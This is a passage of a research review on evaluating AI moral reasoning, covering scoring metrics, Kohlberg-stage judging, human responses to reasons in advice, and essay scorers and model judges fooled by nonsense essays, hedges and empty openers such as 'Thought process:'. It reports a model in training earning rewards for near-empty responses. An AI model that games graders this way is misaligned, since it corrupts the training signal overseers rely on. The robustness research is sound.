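Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*. They took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Some questions gave the premises and asked for the conclusion, and others did the reverse. One argument starts from the premise that it isn't irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees pleasure but cuts you off from reality, and concludes that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. A model judge compared the claims in each answer with a reference answer.

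The score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's claims that match the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference claims that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model lists four conclusions and one of them matches the only conclusion in the reference, its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.25 and its F1 score is 0.4. Models often listed three to six conclusions, and the 12 models in the first test had average scores between 0.39 and 0.51.

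One might conclude that the models padded their answers or couldn't follow the arguments. But the instructions told them to include every conclusion that the premises supported. When Kierans and colleagues instead told newer models how many premises the reference contained, scores on those questions rose sharply:

| Model | Asked for all premises | Told how many | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
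| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

The models presumably had no more knowledge of moral philosophy in the second condition than in the first. The number kept them from adding claims and also revealed something about the reference answer, such as whether it treated two linked ideas as one premise or two. Asking for exactly one conclusion had less predictable effects. It raised GPT-5.1's score on those questions to 0.667 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200, since a model with only one guess scores zero if it is wrong.

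So the low scores reflected a fault in the measure at least as much as in the answers. Suppose the reference has three premises. An answer that gives all three plus three other claims has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. An answer that gives two of the premises and one mistake also scores 0.67, although it misses a premise. The three extra claims in the first answer might be good premises that the reference left out.

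Using a model as the judge made the scores less reliable. If the reference answer treated the wrongness of deception and of breaking promises as one claim, and a model listed them as two, the judge could match neither and give a score of zero. The judge's agreement with a human grader was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kierans and colleagues did not test any people, so it is unclear what score a philosopher would get.

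A checklist of expected considerations, like the one in *MoReBench*, can favour long lists instead, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. In both cases, how good a list appears depends on how the measure treats the extra items, and only reading them can show whether they are padding.

### Moral language and Kohlberg's stages

Elevated moral language is harder to count than hedges or list items. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* used model judges to sort answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife when he can't afford to buy it. He sorted the reasons people gave, rather than their verdicts, into six stages. He thought people move through these stages in order as they mature, although few reach the last.

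The table illustrates them with invented reasons for keeping an employee's illness private, as in the manager's case. It also compares the models' answers with rough figures for human adults.

| Stage | Appeals to | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | "You could lose your job." | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | "She'll owe you a favour." | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Others' expectations | "A good manager wouldn't tell." | 3% | 15% |
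| 4 | Rules and order | "Company policy forbids it." | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Agreements and rights | "She has a right to privacy." | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | "Respect for persons requires it." | 31% | 5% |

The study collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the Heinz case, the trolley problem and a case about breaking a promise. The judges put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. Qwen3-32B had the lowest average stage, at exactly 5. These figures are the paper's main evidence for moral ventriloquism.

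However, the stages describe the kind of reason given, not whether it is sound. As the manager's case showed, an appeal to a grand principle can leave out the reason that matters. "She would be hurt if you told him" is a relevant reason, though it would probably count as stage 3. A high-stage answer can therefore be badly argued, and the stage alone doesn't show whether it is.

It is also unclear how accurately the judges assigned the stages. Three model judges gave similar averages (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47), but they could still have disagreed about individual answers. The study did not validate the stages against human ratings. The judges had also received the same kind of training as the models they judged. If that training favours talk of rights and dignity, the judges may treat such talk as a sign of maturity. The paper acknowledges this circularity.

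There is some evidence that style influenced the judges. Answers rated at higher stages tended to be denser (r = 0.61) and grammatically more complex (r = 0.55), though this may be because abstract principles take more complex sentences to express. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, since a Qwen model trained for coding used a noticeably narrower range of moral words and still averaged 5.33, slightly above GPT-4o's 5.22.

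The choice of dilemmas probably raised the models' stages too. Psychology textbooks discuss the Heinz case at length, often with sample answers for every stage, and models have very likely seen many of these discussions. Models may give more ordinary reasons when someone asks what to tell a colleague. The paper also objects that the models' average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the six dilemmas, which it takes as a sign that they weren't responding to the differences between them. But a model could appeal to a patient's right to the truth in one dilemma and to a fair distribution of food in another, and both answers would be at stage 5.

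The most worrying result is that some models gave reasons at stage 5 or 6 but made choices that the study considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. A real mismatch would be a serious defect, because the model's reasons, however good, would count against its choice. For example, a model might write three paragraphs about a patient's right to the truth and then advise the doctor to lie.

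But choices don't have stages the way reasons do. People at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, so a choice that seems to belong to a lower stage may still follow from the reasons given for it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also reports a fairly close association between reasons and choices across all the models, with a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. A firmer test, which wouldn't require stages, would be to read each answer and judge whether its reasons support its choice.

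## How human readers respond to the markers

Researchers treat human ratings as the standard when they test software that grades arguments, and developers use them to train models. But if readers respond only to wording that sounds like a reason, their ratings are not a good measure of whether an answer's reasons support its choice.

### The copying machine

The most famous evidence that an empty "because" can work as well as a real reason comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz. Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenters had either a few pages to copy or many, and they gave no reason, an empty reason or a real one.

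| Reason given | Agreed, 5 pages | Agreed, 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Everyone who asks to use a copying machine has to make copies, so the second request contains no more information than the first. It still worked as well as the real reason when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. The researchers concluded that people grant small favours out of habit if the request has the usual form, and start to pay attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

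This study is weaker evidence about connectives than its fame suggests. The groups were small, and the difference between 60% and 93% is only five people. No experimenter gave a real reason without "because", as in "I'm in a rush. May I use the machine?", so the study can't show whether "because" made the difference or whether any longer request would have worked as well. In *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated part of the experiment with a wider range of reasons. People agreed less often when the person asking could have avoided the problem, so they must have taken in at least some of what they heard.

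Letting a stranger go first is also different from judging a reason, since people can step aside even if they think the reason is silly. Someone rating moral answers is instructed to think about them, so may be more like the people asked to wait for 20 pages of copying. But a rater with 300 answers to read may well fall back on habit.

### When connectives put readers on guard

Connectives can also make readers more resistant to persuasion. Kamalski, Lentz and colleagues (2008), in *The Forewarning Effect of Coherence Markers in Persuasive Discourse*, compared persuasive texts that spelled out causal relations with versions that left them implicit. Spelling them out made the texts less persuasive when the relation was subjective, meaning that it linked a claim to the writer's argument for it. Marking an objective relation, between a cause and its effect in the world, did not make readers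 more resistant. The explanation is that an explicit "because" after an opinion reminds readers that someone is trying to persuade them, so they look for objections.

The reasons in a moral justification are mostly subjective. Adding "because" could therefore make readers less likely to agree with a moral answer, even if it made the reasoning clearer. The effect may be weaker for people who have asked for advice, since they expect an argument and have less reason to resent one.

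### Advice with good, absurd and missing reasons

In one of the experiments for *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran something close to a moral version of the copying-machine study. They asked 663 people in the UK about everyday dilemmas. In one of these, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. Participants gave their opinion, tried out a language model on other problems, and then answered again after reading advice that they believed came from the model. The advice always recommended the selfish option, but it came in three versions of similar length:

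- One gave plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- Another gave no reasons and filled the space by retelling the dilemma.
- The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might resent the lower price.

Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Those who read plausible reasons or none moved an average of 8.4 points towards the selfish option, with no significant difference between the two groups. Those who read absurd reasons moved an average of 6.9 points towards the altruistic option. The absurd advice about the laptop introduced its first reason with "because", but the word did not make the advice effective. Landes and colleagues infer that people accept a model's recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong, without being persuaded by the reasons.

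In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) similarly found that their 1,269 participants were no more likely to follow moral advice that came with an argument than advice that did not. This was true whether participants believed the advice came from a chatbot or a human moral advisor.

The extra reasons in the laptop dilemma may have had little effect even on attentive readers. The main reason for selling online is the higher price, and the version without reasons already mentioned both prices when it retold the dilemma, so the plausible reasons mostly elaborated on a point readers already had. Some readers may also have considered those reasons carefully and decided that $100 does not justify breaking a promise.

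The reasons affected participants' ratings more than their decisions. Participants rated the model's quality and trustworthiness highest after plausible reasons, lower after none and lowest after absurd ones. The version they read also had a large effect on whether they thought the advice contained good reasons, accounting for 28% of the variation in their answers. This suggests that people can notice missing reasons even when they follow the advice anyway, which is encouraging for the use of ratings as a standard. But plausible reasons are easy to tell from absurd ones. A grader of moral answers has to notice a circular argument or a missing objection, and the experiment did not test that.

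### Ratings of models' moral answers

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared moral explanations by people and by GPT-4. They described five moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy students to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and picked the best explanation for each. They took GPT-4's first answer to the same question, with a limit of 600 characters.

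A sample of 286 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity, then read the ten pairs without knowing that a model had written half the answers. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which writer was more virtuous, and could say they had no preference. The table shows how many more times the average participant picked GPT-4 than the student. Someone who picked GPT-4 six times and the student three times, with no preference once, would score 3.

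| Question | GPT-4's average lead, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

The answers also did not differ significantly in how biased or emotional they seemed. GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence and rationality, which people might well infer from vocabulary. The questions did not cover whether the reasons supported the verdict.

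The two answers about the robbery show how hard it is to tell why people preferred one answer to another. The student wrote that the act was wrong "because he hurt an innocent man", and that the robber took money from a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 called the threat a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". It then added, with "Additionally", that buying drugs with the money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. A reader could prefer GPT-4's answer for its grander language or because it leaves out the student's irrelevant point that the victim works hard. The word "because" can't explain a preference for GPT-4's answer, since only the student used it.

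Aharoni and colleagues removed one marker, opening phrases such as "In my opinion", from both sets of answers because almost all of GPT-4's began with one. They did not match the answers for length, and GPT-4's were about 25% longer on average (405 characters against 324). When participants later learned that a model had written one answer in each pair, 80% identified the model's answer more than half the time. About 70% mentioned word choice as a difference between the answers, and the same share mentioned length.

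Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) responded in the same journal with *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, summarise that paper as finding that specialised language and other sophisticated wording can predispose people to see artificial agents as morally superior.

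That is a plausible explanation of the ratings, especially for intelligence, but showing that the preferred answers had more sophisticated wording would not be enough to establish it. GPT-4 wrote one answer in every pair, so its vocabulary, length and choice of reasons all differed from the student's. With only ten pairs, there is little chance of separating their effects by statistics alone. The original paper warned that style and content are hard to separate because readers work out the meaning from a writer's choice of words. "Autonomy", for example, is a more academic word than "hurt", but it also names a different moral consideration.

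### Matching a columnist's style

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. People rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to Scientific American, which covered an early version of the paper, 900 people recruited online did the rating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, and that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of its advantage.

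Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. The model then answered 20 dilemmas from the column that were published after its release, so it could not have learned his answers in training. The raters in a pilot study were online participants, business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

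With the styles matched, GPT-4's advantage was small. Its average rating for usefulness was only 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the raters had to choose between the two replies without knowing who wrote them, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split. In the main study, with 642 online participants, those who did not know the source chose GPT-4's reply 53.7% of the time.

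GPT-4 had a much clearer lead over the students than over the professional philosopher. Style could explain the difference, but the philosopher's better reasons could explain it just as well. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have needed to compare the same advice from GPT-4 in two styles. They acknowledge that participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

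Ratings can also change when the wording and reasons stay the same. The share of participants who preferred the model's reply fell from 53.7% to 46.8% when labels showed which reply came from the model. Anyone who uses ratings as a standard should therefore at least hide the source.

Readers also seem to have responded to what the advice said. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had seen both labelled replies were less likely to choose the model than people who had seen neither. Meincke and colleagues found that in these cases Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. This suggests that abstract language doesn't always impress readers, though four cases picked out after the fact are weak evidence.

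### When wording suggests a machine

Raters who don't know who wrote an answer may still guess from its wording, and the guess may affect their rating. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with justifications they attributed to a model. But in dilemmas about whether to harm someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, participants still agreed more with a model's answers than with those written by people. They tended to believe that the answers they agreed with were written by humans.

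The connective "additionally" was among the words that predicted whether participants would think a model had written the text, as was "reason". If suspecting a machine makes people agree less, an argument with clear connectives could lose support merely because it looks machine-written. The paper does not test this directly.

In the paper's detailed results, length and typing errors both affected guesses about the author, but neither had a significant effect on agreement. The abstract nevertheless lists both among the cues that influenced agreement.

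Participants may have preferred the model's answers for their verdicts rather than their justifications. The measure of agreement averaged responses to the verdict and to the justification. The preference was significant only for davinci-003, an old GPT-3.5 model, which approved of direct harm less often than the human writers did. Participants who also opposed pushing the man would have agreed with its verdicts more often, whatever they thought of its reasons.

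The researchers also had a model rewrite the answers of davinci-002, an earlier model, to seem more human. The new versions used simpler language, contained occasional spelling mistakes and were limited to 120 characters. In the dilemmas about direct harm, participants showed no significant preference between these and the human answers. The researchers conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. But in these dilemmas, participants had shown no significant preference for davinci-002's original answers over the human ones either. The rewriting may also have removed reasons. "The lie was wrong because she relied on him" takes 43 characters, so a 120-character answer has room for only two sentences of that length.

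### Telling style from clarity

People who prefer the more polished of two moral answers may be swayed by style, or they may be responding to good reasons that clear wording has made easier to see. The essay studies make the second explanation reasonable, since an expert's revisions for cohesion raised the scores for both coherence and quality. The studies of moral answers fit either explanation, because the polished answer and the plain one always gave different reasons. So far, there is good evidence that ordinary readers reject absurd reasons, but little evidence that their ratings show which of two plausible justifications is sounder.

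A better experiment would vary the reasons and the wording independently, as in the four answers to the manager. Experts would first agree on which justifications were sound. The unsound ones should have defects that are easy to miss, such as circularity. All the answers to a dilemma should reach the same verdict and be about the same length. Each reader would see only one answer to each dilemma and would not be told who or what wrote it.

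Suppose that, without connectives, readers give the sound answers an average of 5 out of 7 and the unsound ones 3. The two explanations predict different changes when the researchers add connectives (the numbers are invented):

| | Without connectives | With, if style sways readers | With, if clarity helps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasons | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Unsound reasons | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Looking only at the sound answers, as a study of good advice might do, would not distinguish the explanations. The unsound answers do, because style should improve their ratings while clarity should expose their defects. Both effects could also occur together. Let $\Delta_S$ be the change in the average rating of sound answers and $\Delta_U$ the change for unsound ones. If style adds the same amount to both, and clarity raises the sound answers as much as it lowers the unsound ones, then

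$$\text{style} = \frac{\Delta_S + \Delta_U}{2}, \qquad \text{clarity} = \frac{\Delta_S - \Delta_U}{2}.$$

If connectives raised ratings of the sound answers by 1 point and of the unsound ones by 0.4, style would account for 0.7 points and clarity for 0.3. This assumes that clarity raises ratings of sound answers as much as it lowers ratings of unsound ones, which is questionable because a reader may appreciate a good reason more readily than they spot a bad one. The researchers could check by asking readers to state the main reason in their own words and name any flaw in it. The same design would work for hedges, which people and model judges may respond to differently.

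Clear wording could also help readers follow a circular argument without helping them notice that it is circular. They would then understand the answer better but still rate it too highly. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would get much the same result as if style had swayed the readers.

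## How automated graders respond to the markers

Automated graders are easier to test than people because a researcher can give the same grader an answer with and without a hedge, or a text that has the form of an argument but no content, and compare the scores. Most of these tests used student essays, factual questions or stories, so they bear on ethics only indirectly. But they show how high a text can score when its wording doesn't match its substance.

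### Scoring essays by their features

Essay-scoring software has relied on proxies from the start. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) explains that such systems don't understand an essay as a human reader does. Ellis Page, who built an early system in the 1960s, called the proxies "proxes" and the qualities they stand for "trins".

Some of the early proxes were the markers discussed in this report. *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (Burstein, Kukich and colleagues, 1998) describes the first version of e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces several large American exams. The program measured 57 features of each essay. It treated "perhaps" and "possibly" as words that express a belief in the course of an argument, and "in summary" and "in conclusion" as signs of a summary. It also counted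 "would", "could", "should", "might" and "may" as evidence of varied sentence structure.

For each of 15 exam questions, a regression selected the features that best predicted human marks. The number of words and phrases that signal the development of an argument was a significant predictor for at least 12 of the questions. The automated grader e-rater scored within one point of a human rater about 89% of the time, while two human raters were that close 90% of the time. Agreement within one point is a lenient measure on a six-point scale, since a program that gave every essay a 4 would agree with any mark from 3 to 5.

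One feature rewarded essays for containing more arguments. E-rater used words such as "in conclusion", along with features of grammar, to divide an essay into separate arguments. It then gave each argument a score $s_i$ from 1 to 6 according to how closely its vocabulary resembled that of essays at each grade, and combined the scores of all $n$ arguments as

$$\text{content score} = \frac{\sum s_i + n}{n+1}.$$

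If every argument scores 4, an essay with one argument gets 2.5, one with three gets 3.75 and one with nine gets 4.5. Burstein and colleagues adjusted scores this way because human raters tended to give slightly higher marks to essays with many arguments. But a student could also have raised their score by using a few stock phrases to split one argument into three, as long as the vocabulary of each piece still matched that of good essays.

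The second version, which Attali and Burstein describe, used far fewer features. Its organisation feature compares the essay with a standard five-paragraph plan: an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. Missing parts lower the score, but a fourth main point adds nothing. The development feature is the average length of the parts. These two features generally had the largest weights, and organisation alone had 31% to 33% of the total weight in the models for three school grades. The two features that compared the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic together averaged only 15%.

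The program was trained to identify main points and supporting ideas using essays that people had labelled. It could therefore detect that a sentence was in the position of a supporting idea, but not whether the idea supported anything. Attali and Burstein also acknowledge that a program that scored essays only by length would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid. Close agreement on ordinary essays is therefore weak evidence that a scorer measures what the raters value.

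### Experts who tried to fool e-rater

A better test uses essays written to get the wrong score. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing specialists, linguists and experts in testing and software to write essays that they thought e-rater would score too high or too low. Two human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within a point of the readers on only 65%. Its errors were more often too high than too low.

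E-rater gave the top score to some essays that the readers scored very low. Some of these essays repeated whole paragraphs, and others used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyse. The study concluded that e-rater might not score essays accurately if it were the only grader for an important exam.

ETS responded to such results by keeping a human reader and filtering out suspicious essays. On the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, e-rater gave a second score alongside a human one. In *Stumping e-rater*, a later summary of the experiment, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that later versions of e-rater flagged essays like these as a result of the research. Attali and Burstein say that the second version flagged such essays and did not score them.

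Both replies are reasonable for an exam, but keeping a human reader is harder when the grader has to make tens of thousands of comparisons a day, as in the training run by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues. A filter also catches only the tricks its designers thought of.

### Fluent nonsense and stock phrases

The most famous attack on e-rater used meaningless essays. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes a program that he and three undergraduates wrote in four weeks in 2014. It turns one to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays contains the clause "Although the same gamma ray may receive two different pendulums", which combines a concessive connective ("although") with a modal verb that usually works as a hedge ("may"). Other sentences begin with "Additionally", "Because of" and "Despite the fact that".

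Perelman submitted 19 pairs of these essays to a practice website for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, where e-rater scored them. One essay in each pair was supposed to argue for a position and the other to analyse someone else's argument. Of the 38 essays, 16 got the top score of 6, and even the lowest-scoring pair got two 4s. Fourteen of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the limit of 1,000. This fits his view that e-rater rewards length, although the evidence would be stronger if few of the other 22 were as long.

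The essays combined length, rare words, complex sentences and connectives, so the scores don't show how much the connectives contributed. ETS researchers had tested vocabulary separately by replacing about 5% of the words in student essays with longer and rarer ones, which raised scores only modestly. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Nobody in this exchange ran a similar test for connectives by adding "therefore" and "however" to finished essays and scoring them again.

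In 2018, ETS researchers reported a filter that could identify essays from Perelman's nonsense generator. Perelman replies that students couldn't use the generator in an exam, but could memorise long words and pad their essays, which the filter would probably miss. He also points out that the updated e-rater still gave the nonsense essays moderate to high scores even when it flagged them. In one set of 20,000 such essays, about three quarters got a 5.

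Students had been using stock connectives long before this. Perelman cites a 1983 report from Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of placement essays that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers recognised this as exam preparation. Seeing many of the essays together must have helped, since someone who meets a memorised phrase for the first time may well take it for the student's own. Writing researchers call such phrases shell language, meaning ready-made wording that fits almost any content.

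Shell language may have affected real exam scores too. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays by test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which would be grammatical and well structured but slightly off topic. Perelman instead attributes the gap to e-rater missing many errors with "a" and "the", which are common among native Mandarin speakers. Either or both could explain the difference in scores.

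### Later essay scorers

Scorers based on neural networks, which learn their own features from marked essays, did not reliably solve the problem. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested four of them and EASE, an older program that uses hand-chosen features. They took American high school students' answers to eight questions and made them worse, for example by adding song lyrics, inserting false statements or shuffling the sentences. They also had the programs score nonsense from Perelman's generator.

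Two of the questions asked for an argument, one about the effects of computers on society and the other about whether libraries should remove offensive books. The library question is among the few in this research that are close to ethics. The table shows the average scores for the nonsense, converted so that 0% is the lowest possible mark and 100% the highest.

| Scorer | Computers | Offensive books |
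|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88% | 92% |
| EASE | 80% | 68% |
| Memory-Nets | 64% | 60% |
| LSTM-MoT | 51% | 30% |
| SkipFlow | 40% | 20% |

The paper reports that almost all the models gave the nonsense at least 60% of the available marks, but two of the five gave it much less on both questions. BERT did worst, even though its designers had trained it on off-topic essays and essays with paragraphs out of order to make it harder to fool.

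Shuffling the sentences is the most informative test for connectives, because it leaves every word, and therefore the connective count, unchanged. One student explained how the setting affected a cyclist, beginning with the heat. The shuffled version begins "Another reason is because the road turned into hills", though no earlier reason has been given. When Kabra and colleagues shuffled sentences, broke the grammar or swapped in poorly chosen synonyms, three of the five scorers gave more than half of the damaged answers a higher score than the originals, but LSTM-MoT scored 89% of them lower.

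The researchers also had 200 people score damaged answers. 68.6% scored shuffled answers lower than the originals and 14.5% scored them higher, while 91.8% scored answers with added song lyrics lower. People were much better than most of the programs at noticing that something was wrong, but the paper's claim that every annotator scored the damaged version lower is an overstatement. Fewer people penalised shuffling than lyrics, perhaps because a shuffled answer still contains all its points.

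### Hedged and emphatic answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether model judges ignore hedges and boosters that make no difference to the answer, using 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to say whether the model was correct. The researchers had GPT-4o add hedges such as "I'm not sure" to one copy of each answer and boosters such as "I am confident that" to another, and people then checked the edited copies. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked as correct.

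| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges, all but GPT-4 Turbo, accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a hedge, and for two of them the drop was very large. Boosters did not raise acceptance and usually lowered it a little. GPT-4o was affected much more than Llama 3 70B, although the paper concludes that larger models are more robust.

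People hardly reacted to the hedges. Nine people judged 100 of the answers, with three assigned to each version. They were 87.3% accurate on both plain answers and answers with boosters, and 87.0% accurate on answers with hedges. These figures can't be compared directly with the table, because the 100 answers included incorrect ones. A judge that rejects hedged answers more often will reject more correct ones and more incorrect ones, and the effects on its accuracy partly cancel out. Across all 2,000 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from about 90% to 80% when the answers contained hedges, far more than the 0.3-point drop for people.

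Some of the hedges may have prompted this reaction. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character in a television series. A judge could reasonably be uncertain whether this counts as an answer, though the people who read such responses apparently counted them as answers.

In a second test, with 823 instructions, each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response, but seeing both did not reliably reduce this effect. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when only the correct one had a hedge and 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. Hedges on correct responses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less than in the first test, but they lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo more. Llama 3 70B, for example, fell from 88.5% to 72.0%. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly below chance.

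Hedges could also change which model seemed better. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, responses from GPT-4o beat those from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges only to GPT-4o's responses lowered its win rate to 22.8%.

None of these questions were about ethics, and all five judges date from 2024 or earlier. A penalty for hedging could do more harm in ethics, because the hedge may be part of the right answer. If the dating profile may be years old, "You should probably tell her" is better advice than "You should definitely tell her." A judge that scores the second answer higher overrates the strength of the reasons, and there is no reference answer to check its score against.

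A penalty like this would also affect research on the markers. Henselmans and colleagues compared the rate of hedging in models' moral defences with scores from model judges. If those judges penalized hedging, defences with more hedges would score lower even if their reasons were just as good. An association between hedging and low scores could then reflect the judges' bias rather than weaker reasoning in the defences.

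### Openers with no answer

Some judges accept responses that contain only the opening of an argument. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a model in training began to produce little more than phrases such as "Thought process:" and still received rewards. They then tested a range of judges by submitting such phrases as complete responses. Each judge was given the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to say whether the response matched the reference, so the correct verdict was always no.

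The table gives the share of responses that the judges accepted in a set of factual and common-sense questions on many subjects.

| Whole response | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 59.8% | 70.5% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| "Solution" | 69.6% | 69.2% | 22.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
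| A blank space | 76.8% | 49.7% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A comma | 79.7% | 34.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The judges differed widely in how often they accepted "Thought process:". Two openly available models accepted it about 70% of the time and the smaller Llama 3 8B 73.8%, while the two strongest judges almost never did. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter version accepted it only 11.7% of the time, so larger judges are not always safer.

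GPT-4o gives better evidence than Llama 3 70B that the wording of the openers matters, since it accepted "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time and a comma 0.3% of the time. Llama 3 70B accepted a comma even more often than the openers, so it can't have accepted them mainly because they sound like reasoning. It seems to have accepted almost anything, perhaps because its prompt included the correct answer and it confused that with the answer it was supposed to check. Qwen2.5 72B is somewhere in between.

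The strong judges were also less reliable on other kinds of question. The next table shows how often they accepted "Thought process:" in each of the five datasets.

| Questions | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| General reasoning | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| School arithmetic | 34.0% | 2.6% |
| High school mathematics | 10.8% | 23.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.4% | 34.4% |

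o1 is nearly immune on competition problems and weakest on arithmetic, while Claude is the reverse. Someone who had tested either judge only on its stronger subject would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. A good result on mathematics or general knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe on moral questions, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem either, because on normal responses Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with human graders (kappa 0.88), as did GPT-4o (0.90). Powers and colleagues had found the same weakness in e-rater. Both kinds of grader agreed well with people on typical texts, but much less well on texts chosen to exploit the grader. Zhao and colleagues trained judges that rejected nearly all the empty openers.

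It is hard to say how this would carry over to ethics, because the judges here only had to compare a response with a reference answer, whereas a judge of moral answers usually works from a list of criteria or compares two full answers. A moral answer that consisted only of "Let's consider both sides" would probably fail most criteria. A more realistic danger is an answer that contains a claim of careful weighing but no actual weighing, such as "After weighing her privacy against his need to know, I conclude that you should say nothing," which names two considerations but does not compare them. Evidence that judges accept empty responses does not show whether they would give credit for such a claim.

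### Length and layout

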